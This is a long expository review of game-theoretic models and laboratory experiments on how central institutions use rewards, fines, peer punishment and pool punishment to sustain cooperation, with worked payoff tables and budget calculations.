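# Cost-efficient institutional rewards and punishments for sustaining cooperation in populations

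## The dilemma, the population and the gap an incentive must close

An institutional incentive is a reward or fine that a central body uses to get people to cooperate. For example, fisheries inspectors fine boats that overfish, and teachers praise pupils who behave. Delivering either kind of incentive takes resources, and researchers study how little a central body can spend and still keep a population cooperating. Who funds that body is a dilemma of its own, but many models assume it already has a budget.

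Most of this research uses evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in the 1970s. The theory does not assume that players work out their best move. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that it can describe either successful types leaving more offspring or people imitating those who do better. Work on incentives uses the imitation interpretation. In these models, a cooperator pays a private cost to benefit others, and a defector takes the benefit without paying.

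### Two games and the defector's advantage

In the donation game two players meet, and each decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With c = 1 and b = 2, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing.

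An institution faces a whole population. Take N players, i of them cooperators, and let everyone be equally likely to meet everyone else (a well-mixed population). A cooperator finds i − 1 other cooperators among the N − 1 players it can meet, so it earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average. A defector can meet all i of them and earns bi/(N − 1). Subtract one from the other and i drops out:

g = c + b/(N − 1)

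This gap g is the defector's advantage, and it matters because players copy whoever is ahead. Duong and Han (2021) derive it in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* and write it as a negative number, δ = −g. With b = 2 and c = 1, g is about 1.02 for 100 players and 2 for three players. It exceeds c, the cost of cooperating, because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift.

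The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n members decides whether to contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, larger than 1 and smaller than n, and all members receive equal shares whether or not they contributed. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) illustrates its results with groups of five, c = 1 and r = 2. Each contribution then returns 0.4 to every member, including the contributor.

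| Other contributors in the group | Contribute | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The gap is 0.6 in every row. This is also the defector's advantage in a very large population, g = c(1 − r/n). In a finite population, Duong and Han obtain g = c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))), which is about 0.62 for 100 players.

Some papers change one rule of this game, which changes g considerably. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, divides each contribution only among the other members. A contributor then gets nothing back from its own contribution, so g equals c whatever the value of r. With the numbers above, the institution has to close a gap of 1, compared with 0.6 in Chen and colleagues' game.

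In both games, unlike in most real dilemmas, the gap g does not depend on how many people cooperate. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, state that for this to hold in two-player games, the payoff for mutual cooperation plus the payoff for mutual defection must equal the sum of the two players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects. The condition fails in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too, so the gap changes in size and even sign as the number of cooperators grows.

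### How strategies spread

For a finite population the usual rule of imitation is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics. Pick two players at random. The first adopts the strategy of the second with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (second player's payoff − first player's payoff)))

The number β, the selection intensity, sets how much payoffs count. At β = 0 the first player tosses a coin. In the donation game above, where a defector leads by 1.02, the probabilities are:

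| β | Cooperator copies defector | Defector copies cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 0.004% |

When β is close to zero, no affordable incentive changes behaviour much, because people barely consider payoffs. When β is very large, only the ranking of payoffs matters, so an institution that puts cooperators slightly ahead gets nearly the full effect. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses β = 1 as a value consistent with experiments on human players. That value means little without the payoff units, because multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes. If the same game is quoted in cents instead of euros, β must be divided by a hundred to describe the same behaviour.

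For an infinite population chance averages out, and the replicator equation takes over. If x is the share of cooperators, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)

The factor x(1 − x) appears because copying changes nothing unless the two players differ. In both games the bracket equals −g, so cooperation falls from any starting point towards zero. Traulsen and colleagues derive this equation from the Fermi rule by letting the population grow without limit and keeping selection weak. The equation is still the standard tool. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), for example, applies it to a four-strategy model and uses simulation only for players on a grid.

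### Mutation, fixation and the long run

Imitation can only spread strategies that somebody already plays, so once everybody in a finite population defects, they all keep defecting. Modellers therefore add mutation, also called exploration, in which a player now and then switches strategy regardless of payoff. A lone mutant's strategy usually dies out, but occasionally it takes over the whole population, which is called fixation.

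Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability of fixation for any process in which the number of cooperators moves by one step at a time. What matters is the ratio γ between the chance of losing a cooperator and the chance of gaining one. Under the Fermi rule with a constant gap, γ = exp(βg), and a single cooperator takes over with probability

1 / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−1))

If payoffs play no role, γ is 1 and the probability is 1/N, or 1% among 100 players. In the donation game with β = 0.01, it falls to about 0.6%, while a single defector among 99 cooperators takes over with probability 1.6%. With β = 1, the defector takes over 64% of the time and the cooperator has practically no chance of doing so.

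These two probabilities also determine the long-run frequency of cooperation, at least when mutations are rare. The population then stays in one uniform state until a mutant takes over, and it spends more time in whichever state is harder to invade. If ρ_C is the probability that a lone cooperator takes over and ρ_D is the same probability for a lone defector, the long-run share of cooperation is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). At β = 0.01, this gives 27% cooperation with no incentive, which is due to noise.

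*Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* puts the upper limit for rare mutation at a rate of 1/(N + 2) when payoffs play no role, which is just under 1% for 100 players. Below this rate the population spends most of its time near a uniform state, and above it the two strategies stay mixed. People in laboratory games change strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume, so the rare-mutation formulas are best treated as an approximation that makes the algebra possible.

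### The first principle

Now let an institution raise each cooperator's payoff by an amount θ, or lower each defector's payoff by θ. Either way the defector's lead shrinks from g to g − θ, and that quantity replaces g in every formula above. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(θ − g). If θ is below g cooperation dies out more slowly, and if θ is above g it spreads. In the finite population the long-run share of cooperation becomes

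1 / (1 + exp(β(N − 1)(g − θ)))

The switch to cooperation is sharper when β is larger. For 100 players and β = 1, an incentive equal to the gap of 1.02 yields cooperation half of the time, and an incentive of 1.07 yields it more than 99% of the time. With β = 0.01, an incentive of 1.07 yields cooperation only about 51% of the time.

A reward and a fine of equal size change behaviour equally well. Paying θ to every cooperator is equivalent to fining every defector θ and then paying θ to everybody. The payment to everybody leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged, and the copying rules depend only on those differences.

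Whether rewards or fines cost more in total depends on how many people cooperate. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Pamela Oliver: if an arts fund needs contributions from only 5% of the population, it can print the donors' names in a programme, and it would be wasteful to punish the other 95%. In the population of 100, with θ = 1.1 and a cost of one unit for every unit added to or taken from someone's payoff, rewards cost 11 per round and fines cost 99 when ten people cooperate. When ninety people cooperate, rewards cost 99 and fines cost 11.

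Chen and colleagues define leverage as the change in the recipient's payoff per unit the institution spends. A fine with a leverage of 1.5 closes the gap of 1.02 at a cost of 0.68 per defector. Listing donors in a programme presumably has high leverage, because printing costs little and donors like to see their names. A cash bonus with heavy paperwork has leverage below 1.

### Two ways of counting the money

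Differences in accounting conventions explain much of the apparent disagreement among papers in this field about how large an incentive must be and whether rewards or fines work better.

One convention fixes the amount the institution spends per recipient. In Duong and Han's model, the institution pays a preset θ for every cooperator it rewards or every defector it fines, so total spending depends on the number of recipients. The other convention fixes a budget per group. In Chen and colleagues' model, the institution has a sum nu for each group of n, where u is the budget per member. It divides the whole sum among that group's cooperators or defectors, so the size of each reward or fine depends on how many people share it. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) uses the same convention.

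The table below shows the difference for the public goods game with a gap of 0.6. The two middle columns use a price of 0.7 per recipient, and the last two use a budget of 0.3 per member, or 1.5 for the group of five. Leverage is 1 throughout.

| Cooperators in the group | Total cost of rewards at 0.7 each | Total cost of fines at 0.7 each | Reward per cooperator from 1.5 | Fine per defector from 1.5 |
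|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

At a price of 0.7 per head, both rewards and fines exceed the gap in every row, and only the total cost varies. A fixed budget sets the total cost, but the size of each reward or fine then depends on the number of cooperators. Rewards exceed 0.6 when cooperators are few and fall below it when they are many, while fines follow the opposite pattern. Selection can therefore change direction partway to full cooperation in a fixed-budget model, which cannot happen in these two games when the institution pays a constant price per head.

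The conventions also produce very different numbers for the same dilemma. With a gap of 0.6 and five players, a budget of 0.12 per member is enough to tip a lone cooperator's decision, because that cooperator collects all five shares. The recipient gets 0.6 under both conventions, but someone who reads 0.12 as the size of the incentive will think it is a fifth of what Duong and Han would require.

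The papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. Chen and colleagues use δ for the budget per member, while Duong and Han use it for the payoff gap. Duong and Han use θ for the change in the recipient's payoff. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses θ for the money the institution spends, so the recipient's payoff changes by θ times the leverage.

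### Three kinds of cost

The first cost is moving a population to cooperation. Chen and colleagues measure it as everything the institution spends between the appearance of a single cooperator among defectors and full cooperation. The smallest sufficient incentive may not be the cheapest, because it works slowly and the institution pays throughout. Under the replicator equation, with g = 0.6 and a constant reward θ per cooperator, the spending needed to lift cooperation from 1% to 99% is proportional to θ/(θ − g). A reward of 0.7 takes about 92 units of time and costs 32 per member of the population, while a reward of 1.2 takes 15 units and costs 9. Fines of the same sizes cost the same over this range because the path is symmetrical.

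Maintaining cooperation is a separate cost, and in this cost rewards and fines are not symmetric. At 99% cooperation, a reward of 1.2 costs 1.19 per member per unit of time for as long as the institution maintains cooperation, while the fine costs 0.012. Chen and colleagues measure this cost as the spending needed to recover full cooperation after one defector appears. Duong and Han instead average over mutants arising in all-cooperator and all-defector populations, weighting the spending at each mix of strategies by the time the population spends there. Their sum covers only periods when both strategies are present, so it excludes rewards paid while everyone cooperates. A budget for a permanent reward scheme would have to add those rewards.

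Most of these calculations leave out the cost of monitoring. Duong and colleagues assume that the institution always knows how many people cooperate. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation* (2023), a study of incentives on networks, compares schemes that need different amounts of information about players' neighbourhoods, and acknowledges that the comparison excludes the cost of gathering it. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a society pays for law enforcement even if no one breaks the law. On that view, an institution that fines defectors when 99% of people cooperate spends almost nothing on the punishments themselves but still pays to maintain enforcement.

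Imperfect detection also raises the fine an institution needs. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a shared resource, such as a fishery, where an inspector catches users who overharvest with probability p. A violator's expected loss is p times the fine, so closing a gap of 1.02 requires a fine of at least 2.04 if the institution catches half of all defectors, and at least 20.4 if it catches 5%.

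In one example, the fine is 0.5 and the resource regrows at a moderate rate. With p = 0.5, everyone eventually obeys the rules. With p = 0.05, the population settles at 84% cooperators, and the resource drops from about 17% of its capacity to 10%. The model includes no inspection cost. If it did, a higher fine with fewer inspections would seem cheaper, as long as the inspector never fines the wrong person.

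## Peer punishment, pool punishment and who pays for the sanctions

A population without an outside funder has to pay for its own punishments and rewards. These sanctions then become a second public good, because everyone gains from the cooperation they secure, but each person does better if others pay for them. Someone who contributes to the original public good but not to the sanctions is a second-order free rider.

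Members can share the cost of punishment in two ways. Under peer punishment, individuals fine defectors after the game at their own expense. Under pool punishment, they pay into a sanctioning fund before the game, even if no one later defects, as residents pay for a police force.

### How peer punishment unravels

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compare the two systems in groups of five drawn from a population of 100. Contributing costs 1, and each contribution grows to 3, which the four other members share. If all five contribute, each earns 2. A peer punisher contributes and then pays 0.7 for every defector in the group, and each of those defectors loses 0.7. A group with one defector and four contributors has these payoffs:

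| Punishers among the four contributors | Defector | Contributor who does not punish | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | – | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.25 | – |

With four punishers, the defector earns less than anyone else in the group. But a punisher always earns 0.7 less than a contributor who leaves the punishing to others, so non-punishers become more common relative to punishers whenever there is a defector to fine.

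If the punishers drive out all the defectors anyway, everyone earns 2, and nobody can tell punishers from non-punishers because there is nobody to punish. Since payoffs are equal, the number of non-punishers drifts at random, and a single non-punisher has a 1% chance of eventually replacing all the punishers.

This drift does no harm until a defector appears. A lone defector earns 3 from other people's contributions and loses, on average, 2.8 times the share of punishers among the other 99 players. Contributors earn just under 2. Once fewer than about 37 punishers remain, the defector earns more than they do, and others start to copy the defector.

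Peer punishers could try to prevent this by fining non-punishers too, but they can recognise a non-punisher only when that person fails to fine a defector in the group. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, point out that peer punishment may therefore, ironically, last longer if a few defectors survive. Fining non-punishers also costs money, so it creates third-order free riders, who fine defectors but not non-punishers. Fining them creates the same problem at the next level, and so on without end.

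A fund that collects its fees in advance avoids this problem. Everyone can see who has paid, even if nobody defects, and the fund can fine those who have not. There is no further level of free riding, because anyone who avoids the cost of fining non-payers is a non-payer too.

### Five strategies and the option of staying out

The model of Sigmund and colleagues has five strategies:

| Strategy | Before the game | In the game | After the game |
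|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Pays nothing | Contributes 1 | Pays nothing |
| Defector | Pays nothing | Contributes nothing | Pays any fines |
| Non-participant | Stays out | Earns 1 elsewhere | Pays nothing |
| Pool punisher | Pays a fee of 0.7 | Contributes 1 | Pays nothing |
| Peer punisher | Pays nothing | Contributes 1 | Pays 0.7 per defector |

Each defector loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. With second-order fines, cooperators and peer punishers also lose this amount because they have not paid into the fund.

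The option of staying out gets cooperation started. If everybody defects, everybody earns nothing, so non-participants do better and take over. A lone contributor among non-participants finds no partner and earns 1 like everyone else. Half of the time, this player drops out before anyone follows. Otherwise, a second player joins, the two earn more than 1 when they meet, and others copy them. Widespread contribution then attracts defectors, and the cycle starts again.

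If participation is compulsory, the population ends up defecting. The first pool punisher among 99 defectors earns −1.7, while the expected fine on each defector is less than 0.03. The first peer punisher earns −3.8, because it has four defectors in its group to fine. This limits what the model can explain, since nobody can opt out of some shared problems, such as climate change.

With voluntary participation, very strong imitation and very rare mutation, the population of 100 spends the following percentages of its time in each state:

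| Sanctions available | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| Pool, no second-order fines | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | – |
| Pool, second-order fines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Peer, with or without second-order fines | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 94 |
| Both, no second-order fines | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Both, second-order fines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

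Without second-order fines, pool punishers prevail only one seventh of the time. They can take over only from non-participants, and plain cooperators are just as likely to do so. Any cooperator who appears among established pool punishers saves the fee of 0.7, so cooperators displace them. Defectors then displace the cooperators.

Second-order fines reverse this result. A cooperator among pool punishers still saves 0.7 but now loses 2.8 in fines, and a defector saves about 1.7 but also loses 2.8. No single player gains by switching, so pool punishment stays in place once it has taken over.

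When peer and pool punishment are both available without second-order fines, peer punishers prevail (3N + 6)/(3N + 23) of the time, where N is the population size. This share rises with N because non-punishers can replace peer punishers only by drift, which succeeds with probability 1/N. Second-order fines make no difference to peer punishers when mutations are very rare, because exposing a non-punisher requires a punisher, a non-punisher and a defector in the same group, and the population never contains more than two strategies at once.

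The figure of 95% is therefore fragile. In simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, a mutation rate of about 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation under peer punishment, and most players then stayed out of the game. Pool punishment with second-order fines withstood much higher rates. People in laboratory games explore often, so this robustness is probably a stronger argument for pool punishment than the percentages in the table.

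### The standing cost of a fund

When nobody defects, peer punishment costs nothing, but pool punishers still pay their fee, so each earns 1.3 instead of 2. In a population of 100 pool punishers, the fees total 70 units per round. Sigmund and colleagues summarise the result as "efficiency is traded for stability".

The loss looks larger when compared with staying out, which earns 1, because the fee cuts the gain from taking part from 1 to 0.3. If the fee were above 1, people would do better by staying out. A self-funded institution in a voluntary game therefore can't charge its members more than they gain from cooperating.

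The fee also increases the fine the fund needs, because fines have to cover both a defector's advantage over a cooperator and the fee. In this game a defector earns about 1.03 more than a cooperator and 1.73 more than a pool punisher, who has also paid the fee.

The size of the loss depends on the fee, which the model assumes. A fee of 0.1 would reduce income by only 5%, and the fund would be just as stable if the fines stayed the same. The model does not include the cost of inspectors or courts, so it cannot be used to determine which fee is realistic.

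### Local and central enforcement

The model so far assumes a well-mixed population. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) instead place players on a square grid, where each player belongs to five overlapping groups and copies only neighbours. Players cannot opt out of the game, and there are no second-order fines. Pool punishers still survive, and they take over the grid for some combinations of fee and fine.

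Pool punishers survive because enforcement is local. A defector pays the fine only if its group includes a pool punisher, so clusters of punishers protect themselves. Cooperators elsewhere have no protection. When contributions only double in value, defectors overrun these second-order free riders, who would otherwise displace the punishers.

In this model, a higher fine can also be counterproductive. With a fee of 0.01, raising the fine changes the grid from all defectors to a mixture of defectors and punishers, then to all punishers. Raising it further weakens defectors so much that cooperators survive and spread by replacing punishers. All three strategies then replace one another in a continuing cycle across the grid, and the number of punishers falls as the fine increases.

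*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) also uses a grid but reaches the opposite conclusion about second-order fines. Its fund fines free riders whoever their neighbours are, and Perc checks whether the punishers' fees cover the cost of doing so. Cooperators get the same protection as punishers and differ only in paying the second-order fine instead of the fee, so punishers prevail only if that fine exceeds the fee.

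In one of his examples, the fee is 1 and cooperators pay half the fine that defectors pay. Cooperators displace the punishers when defectors pay 1.99, but the punishers displace the cooperators when defectors pay 2.01. Under favourable conditions, the fund can then balance its books even if up to half of the players defect, but even a few surviving cooperators prevent this.

The two results are compatible because the models differ in who benefits from enforcement. A village that hires its own watchman keeps most of the benefit, and villages without one suffer. A national police force protects people whether or not they have paid for it, so it needs a way to make them pay.

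The results on local enforcement can depend on population size. In one run by Szolnoki and colleagues, punishers took over a grid 390 players wide, although the three-way cycle is the more stable outcome for those settings. From a random start, they needed grids more than 1,500 players wide to find the cycle reliably. A real community may be too small to follow the long-run prediction.

### Starting a fund with rewards

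Voluntary participation gets a punishment fund started in a population of 100, but not in a very large one. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows that a few pool punishers cannot spread in an infinite population, even if others can stay out. The punishers pay the fee but are too few for the fines to change anyone's behaviour.

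The proposed solution is a reward fund. Some players, called rewarders, contribute to the public good and also donate to the fund, and an outside source increases their donations, as in a charity's matching fund. Everyone who contributed to the public good shares the proceeds, and pool punishers receive a larger share.

A reward fund is easier to start than a punishment fund because donors get some of their own money back. A lone rewarder among defectors collects the whole sum. Rewarders can therefore spread if

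g < donation × (multiplier − 1)

where g is the defector's advantage. In groups of five with c = 1 and r = 3, g is 0.4, so a fund that doubles donations works if each rewarder gives more than 0.4.

Once rewarders are common, their fund gives pool punishers enough to spread too. Second-order fines then remove the plain cooperators. As the punishers multiply, they also earn more than the rewarders, who disappear, leaving only pool punishment. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to green-car subsidies that end once they have served their purpose.

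The sequence also works when participation is compulsory, so it applies more widely than the route through non-participants. It still needs second-order fines, without which the population cycles between strategies and never settles on pool punishment. It also needs outside money to match the donations, but only for a limited time.

### What people choose in experiments

Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 public goods experiment, which Sigmund and colleagues describe as the first to include punishment, used pool punishment. Players decided whether to pay into a punishment fund before deciding whether to contribute to the public good. The idea was that people who do not expect voluntary cooperation to work will pay for a system that enforces it. Yamagishi later replicated the main findings with 48 four-person groups of North Americans. The Americans trusted others more than Japanese participants did,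 and they cooperated more when there were no sanctions. He had also predicted that the two nationalities would pay different amounts towards sanctions, but he found no difference.

Later experiments let people choose which system to live under. In *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, Gürerk (2007) reports an experiment he ran with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, first published in 2006. They divided 84 participants into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, participants chose between a community with peer sanctions and one without, then decided how much of 20 money units to contribute. Members of the sanctioning community could spend one unit to take three from someone else or to give someone else one.

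At first, only 37% of participants chose the sanctioning community, and its members earned 38.1 units, compared with 44.4 in the other community. Heavy punishment accounted for much of the difference. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free riders in the other community. By the last round, 93% of participants had joined the sanctioning community, and they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 units.

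The second-order problem was mild. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned less than 2% less than those who did not, because there was little left to punish. Most newcomers also started punishing as soon as they arrived, although doing so did not raise their earnings. The models above do not capture this conformity, since their players copy only behaviour that earns more.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023) repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants. Five laboratories met all the preset criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community was not significantly more profitable. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate at all, as between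 53% and 69% of participants chose them in the first round.

Those studies offered only peer sanctions. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) directly tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues. Groups of five played ten rounds without second-order fines and then fifteen rounds with them. Contributing cost €0.50, and so did paying into the pool, which the instructions called the police. A peer punisher paid €0.50 for each person punished. Under both peer and pool punishment, a defector lost €1 per punisher.

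Second-order fines made no significant difference in the six groups that had only peer punishment. Another six groups had only the pool. Players rarely paid into it at first, but most did once it fined second-order free riders. Cooperation rose, but average earnings fell by about a third because of the fee. Full cooperation earns €1.05 per round without the fee and €0.55 with it.

The remaining eight groups had both systems. After second-order fines began, pool punishers were in the majority in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost vanished. This fits the model. But even before those fines, players used the pool slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts that peer punishers should dominate.

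Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, assigned 238 students in Vienna to 18 groups of 12 to 14 people for 50 rounds. In each round, a student could join a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with pool punishment, or could stay out. In half of the groups, pool punishment included fines for second-order free riders.

| | Pool without second-order fines | Pool with second-order fines |
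|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the pool in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the pool in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Both sets of groups started with similar preferences, so the difference arose from experience. Players who joined the pool game paid into the fund in 54 of 1,149 decisions without second-order fines, and in 3,155 of 3,174 with them. About 71% of those who switched strategy moved to one that was earning more in their group, which gives some support to the imitation rules in the models.

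The supposed loss of efficiency nearly disappeared in this experiment. With second-order fines in the pool, players averaged 4.46 units per round in the pool game and 4.49 in the peer game. Under full cooperation, they would have earned 4.5 in the pool game and 5 in the peer game. The fee cost pool players half a unit, but players in the peer game lost about as much to the remaining free riding and to the punishment itself. The standing cost of a fund should therefore be compared with what peer punishment achieves in practice, which is less than full cooperation.

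Peer punishment might have done even worse under realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not allow players to retaliate or to fine cooperators, as people do in some other experiments. They also ruled out bribery, a choice that favours the pool. Their fund kept unused money, and they suggest that refunding part of it would improve the institution.

### Voting for sanctions

Players who choose between communities decide only for themselves, whereas in a group vote the majority's decision applies to everyone, including those who voted against the sanctioning system.

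Zhang and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran had fixed groups of five play 24 rounds and vote at intervals between pairs of systems, such as peer punishment and a formal scheme. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran varied the terms of the formal scheme. Zhang and colleagues report that peer punishment did remarkably well in both experiments, in votes and in earnings, while the formal schemes, which had no second-order fines, did poorly.

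The result may depend on whether individuals or teams vote. Kamei and Tabero (2022), in *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, compared individuals with teams that made each decision together. Teams acted more efficiently. They voted for higher sanction rates when they had chosen a formal scheme, and punished low contributors when they had chosen peer punishment. Many institutions have organisations such as firms or governments as members, so experiments on individuals may underestimate how well those members would choose.

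*Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) models people who learn from their own experience and from watching others, then vote either as a group or by moving elsewhere. They can solve the funding problem by voting to adopt costly punishment, but the institution is in danger when the voting group and the public good differ in scale. Suppose ten towns around a lake vote separately on whether to pay for fishing patrols. Each town benefits from patrols that the others fund, so each has a reason to vote no. If all ten vote together, no town can leave the others to pay. A comparison with existing experiments largely confirmed the model's main results.

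### What outside funding changes

An overseer with its own budget avoids second-order free riding by the people it oversees, because they have no fee to evade. It can also start work in a population of defectors, even if participation is compulsory. Its fines can be smaller too. In the game of Sigmund and colleagues, an overseer that charges no fee needs an expected fine of just over 1.03 to deter defectors, while a self-funded pool needs 1.73.

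Outside funding does not make enforcement cheaper to run. If inspectors cost 70 units per round, somebody still has to pay for them. An overseer may also have to spend more on information than peer punishers do, because peer punishers learn who defected by playing the game.

If several governments or companies fund the overseer, each would prefer the others to pay, so the second-order problem reappears among the funders. They can solve it with a binding agreement that penalises non-payment, which is a second-order fine. A single funder does not have this problem, but the people under its authority lose some control because they cannot withhold payment if the overseer treats them badly, as members of a self-funded pool can.

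## Reward or punishment under a fixed budget

If an overseer with its own money pays a set amount per person, choosing between rewards and fines affects only the total cost. If it has a fixed sum to divide within each group, the choice also affects whether cooperation survives.

### Diluted rewards and concentrated fines

Take groups of n people drawn at random from a very large population in which a share x cooperates. The budget is u per member, or nu per group. The institution pays rewards whenever a group contains at least one cooperator, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n. The average group contains nx cooperators, so the average reward per cooperator is

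reward = u × (1 − (1 − x)^n) / x

The same reasoning gives the average fine per defector:

fine = u × (1 − x^n) / (1 − x)

Chen and colleagues derive both expressions and multiply each by its leverage.

In the public goods game with groups of five, c = 1 and r = 2, the defector's advantage g is 0.6. With a leverage of 1, a budget of 0.3 per member then produces these incentives:

| Share of cooperators | Average reward per cooperator | Average fine per defector |
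|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Near 100% | 0.30 | 1.50 |

If the institution only rewards, cooperation spreads from a handful of people until it reaches 48% of the population. At that point the reward has fallen to 0.6, which offsets the defector's advantage. Above 48% the reward is too small and cooperation declines, so the population settles at 48% wherever it starts. The institution must keep paying almost its full budget to hold it there.

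If the institution only fines defectors, the same budget can lead to full cooperation or none, depending on the initial share of cooperators. Above 52%, each defector loses more than 0.6 and defectors disappear. Below 52%, the budget is spread over too many defectors, and cooperation collapses.

These effects depend on two budget thresholds. Rewards do nothing until u exceeds g/n, or 0.12 here, at which point a lone cooperator, who collects the whole sum nu, gains more than g. They bring full cooperation only when u exceeds g, or 0.6, because everyone then shares the money. For fines, a budget of 0.12 is enough to deter a lone defector and so protect full cooperation once it exists, but converting a population of defectors takes 0.6.

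In larger groups, protection appears to need only a very small budget per member. With r = 2 and groups of 50, g is 0.96, and a budget of about 0.02 per member deters a lone defector because the institution can concentrate the whole group's budget on that person. At a budget of 0.6 per member, a lone defector would lose 30 units for withholding a contribution of one unit. Few real institutions could collect such a fine, and a cap on fines would raise the budget needed for protection.

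### First carrot, then stick

Since rewards are strong when cooperators are rare and fines are strong when defectors are rare, an institution can start with rewards and switch to fines later. Chen and colleagues call this policy "first carrot, then stick" and prove that it promotes cooperation as strongly as a given budget allows.

The proof is short. Let w be the share of the budget that goes to rewards. The total incentive to cooperate is

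w × reward + (1 − w) × fine

where the reward and the fine are the amounts the full budget would buy. This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. At 25% cooperators, for example, the budget of 0.3 buys an incentive of 0.92 if it all goes to rewards, 0.40 if it all goes to fines, and 0.66 if the institution splits it equally. The best rule is therefore all reward or all punishment at every moment.

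When reward and punishment have equal leverage, their formulas are mirror images and cross at 50% cooperators, so the institution should switch between them at that point. The defector's advantage affects both options equally and drops out of the comparison. The switching point is therefore the same for any budget and any value of r, so the institution can find it without knowing exactly how tempting defection is.

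The incentive is weakest at the switch, where it equals 1.9375u in groups of five. It has to exceed 0.6 even there, so the required budget is 0.6/1.9375, or about 0.31. The table shows what different budgets achieve:

| Budget per member | Rewards alone settle at | Fines alone need a start above | Switching at 50%, from a few cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 74% | Settles at 26% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 52% | Settles at 48% |
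| 0.4 | 66% | 34% | Full cooperation |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% | Full cooperation |

A budget slightly above the minimum also makes the timing of the switch from rewards to fines less critical. With 0.4 per member, rewards work until 66% of members cooperate and fines work from 34%, so the institution can switch anywhere in between and still reach full cooperation. With 0.31, it has to switch almost exactly at 50%.

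With equal leverage, switching can cut the required budget by at most half. The budget required for a group of size n is g/(2 − 2^(1−n)), which is two thirds of g for pairs and approaches half of g for large groups.

Unequal leverage changes the point at which the institution should switch from rewards to fines. If fines have a leverage of 1.5 and rewards a leverage of 1, it should switch at about 38% cooperators and needs a budget of 0.25, compared with 0.4 for fines alone. Once fines are five times as effective as rewards per unit of money, rewards are unnecessary in groups of five, because fines are at least as strong even when everyone defects.

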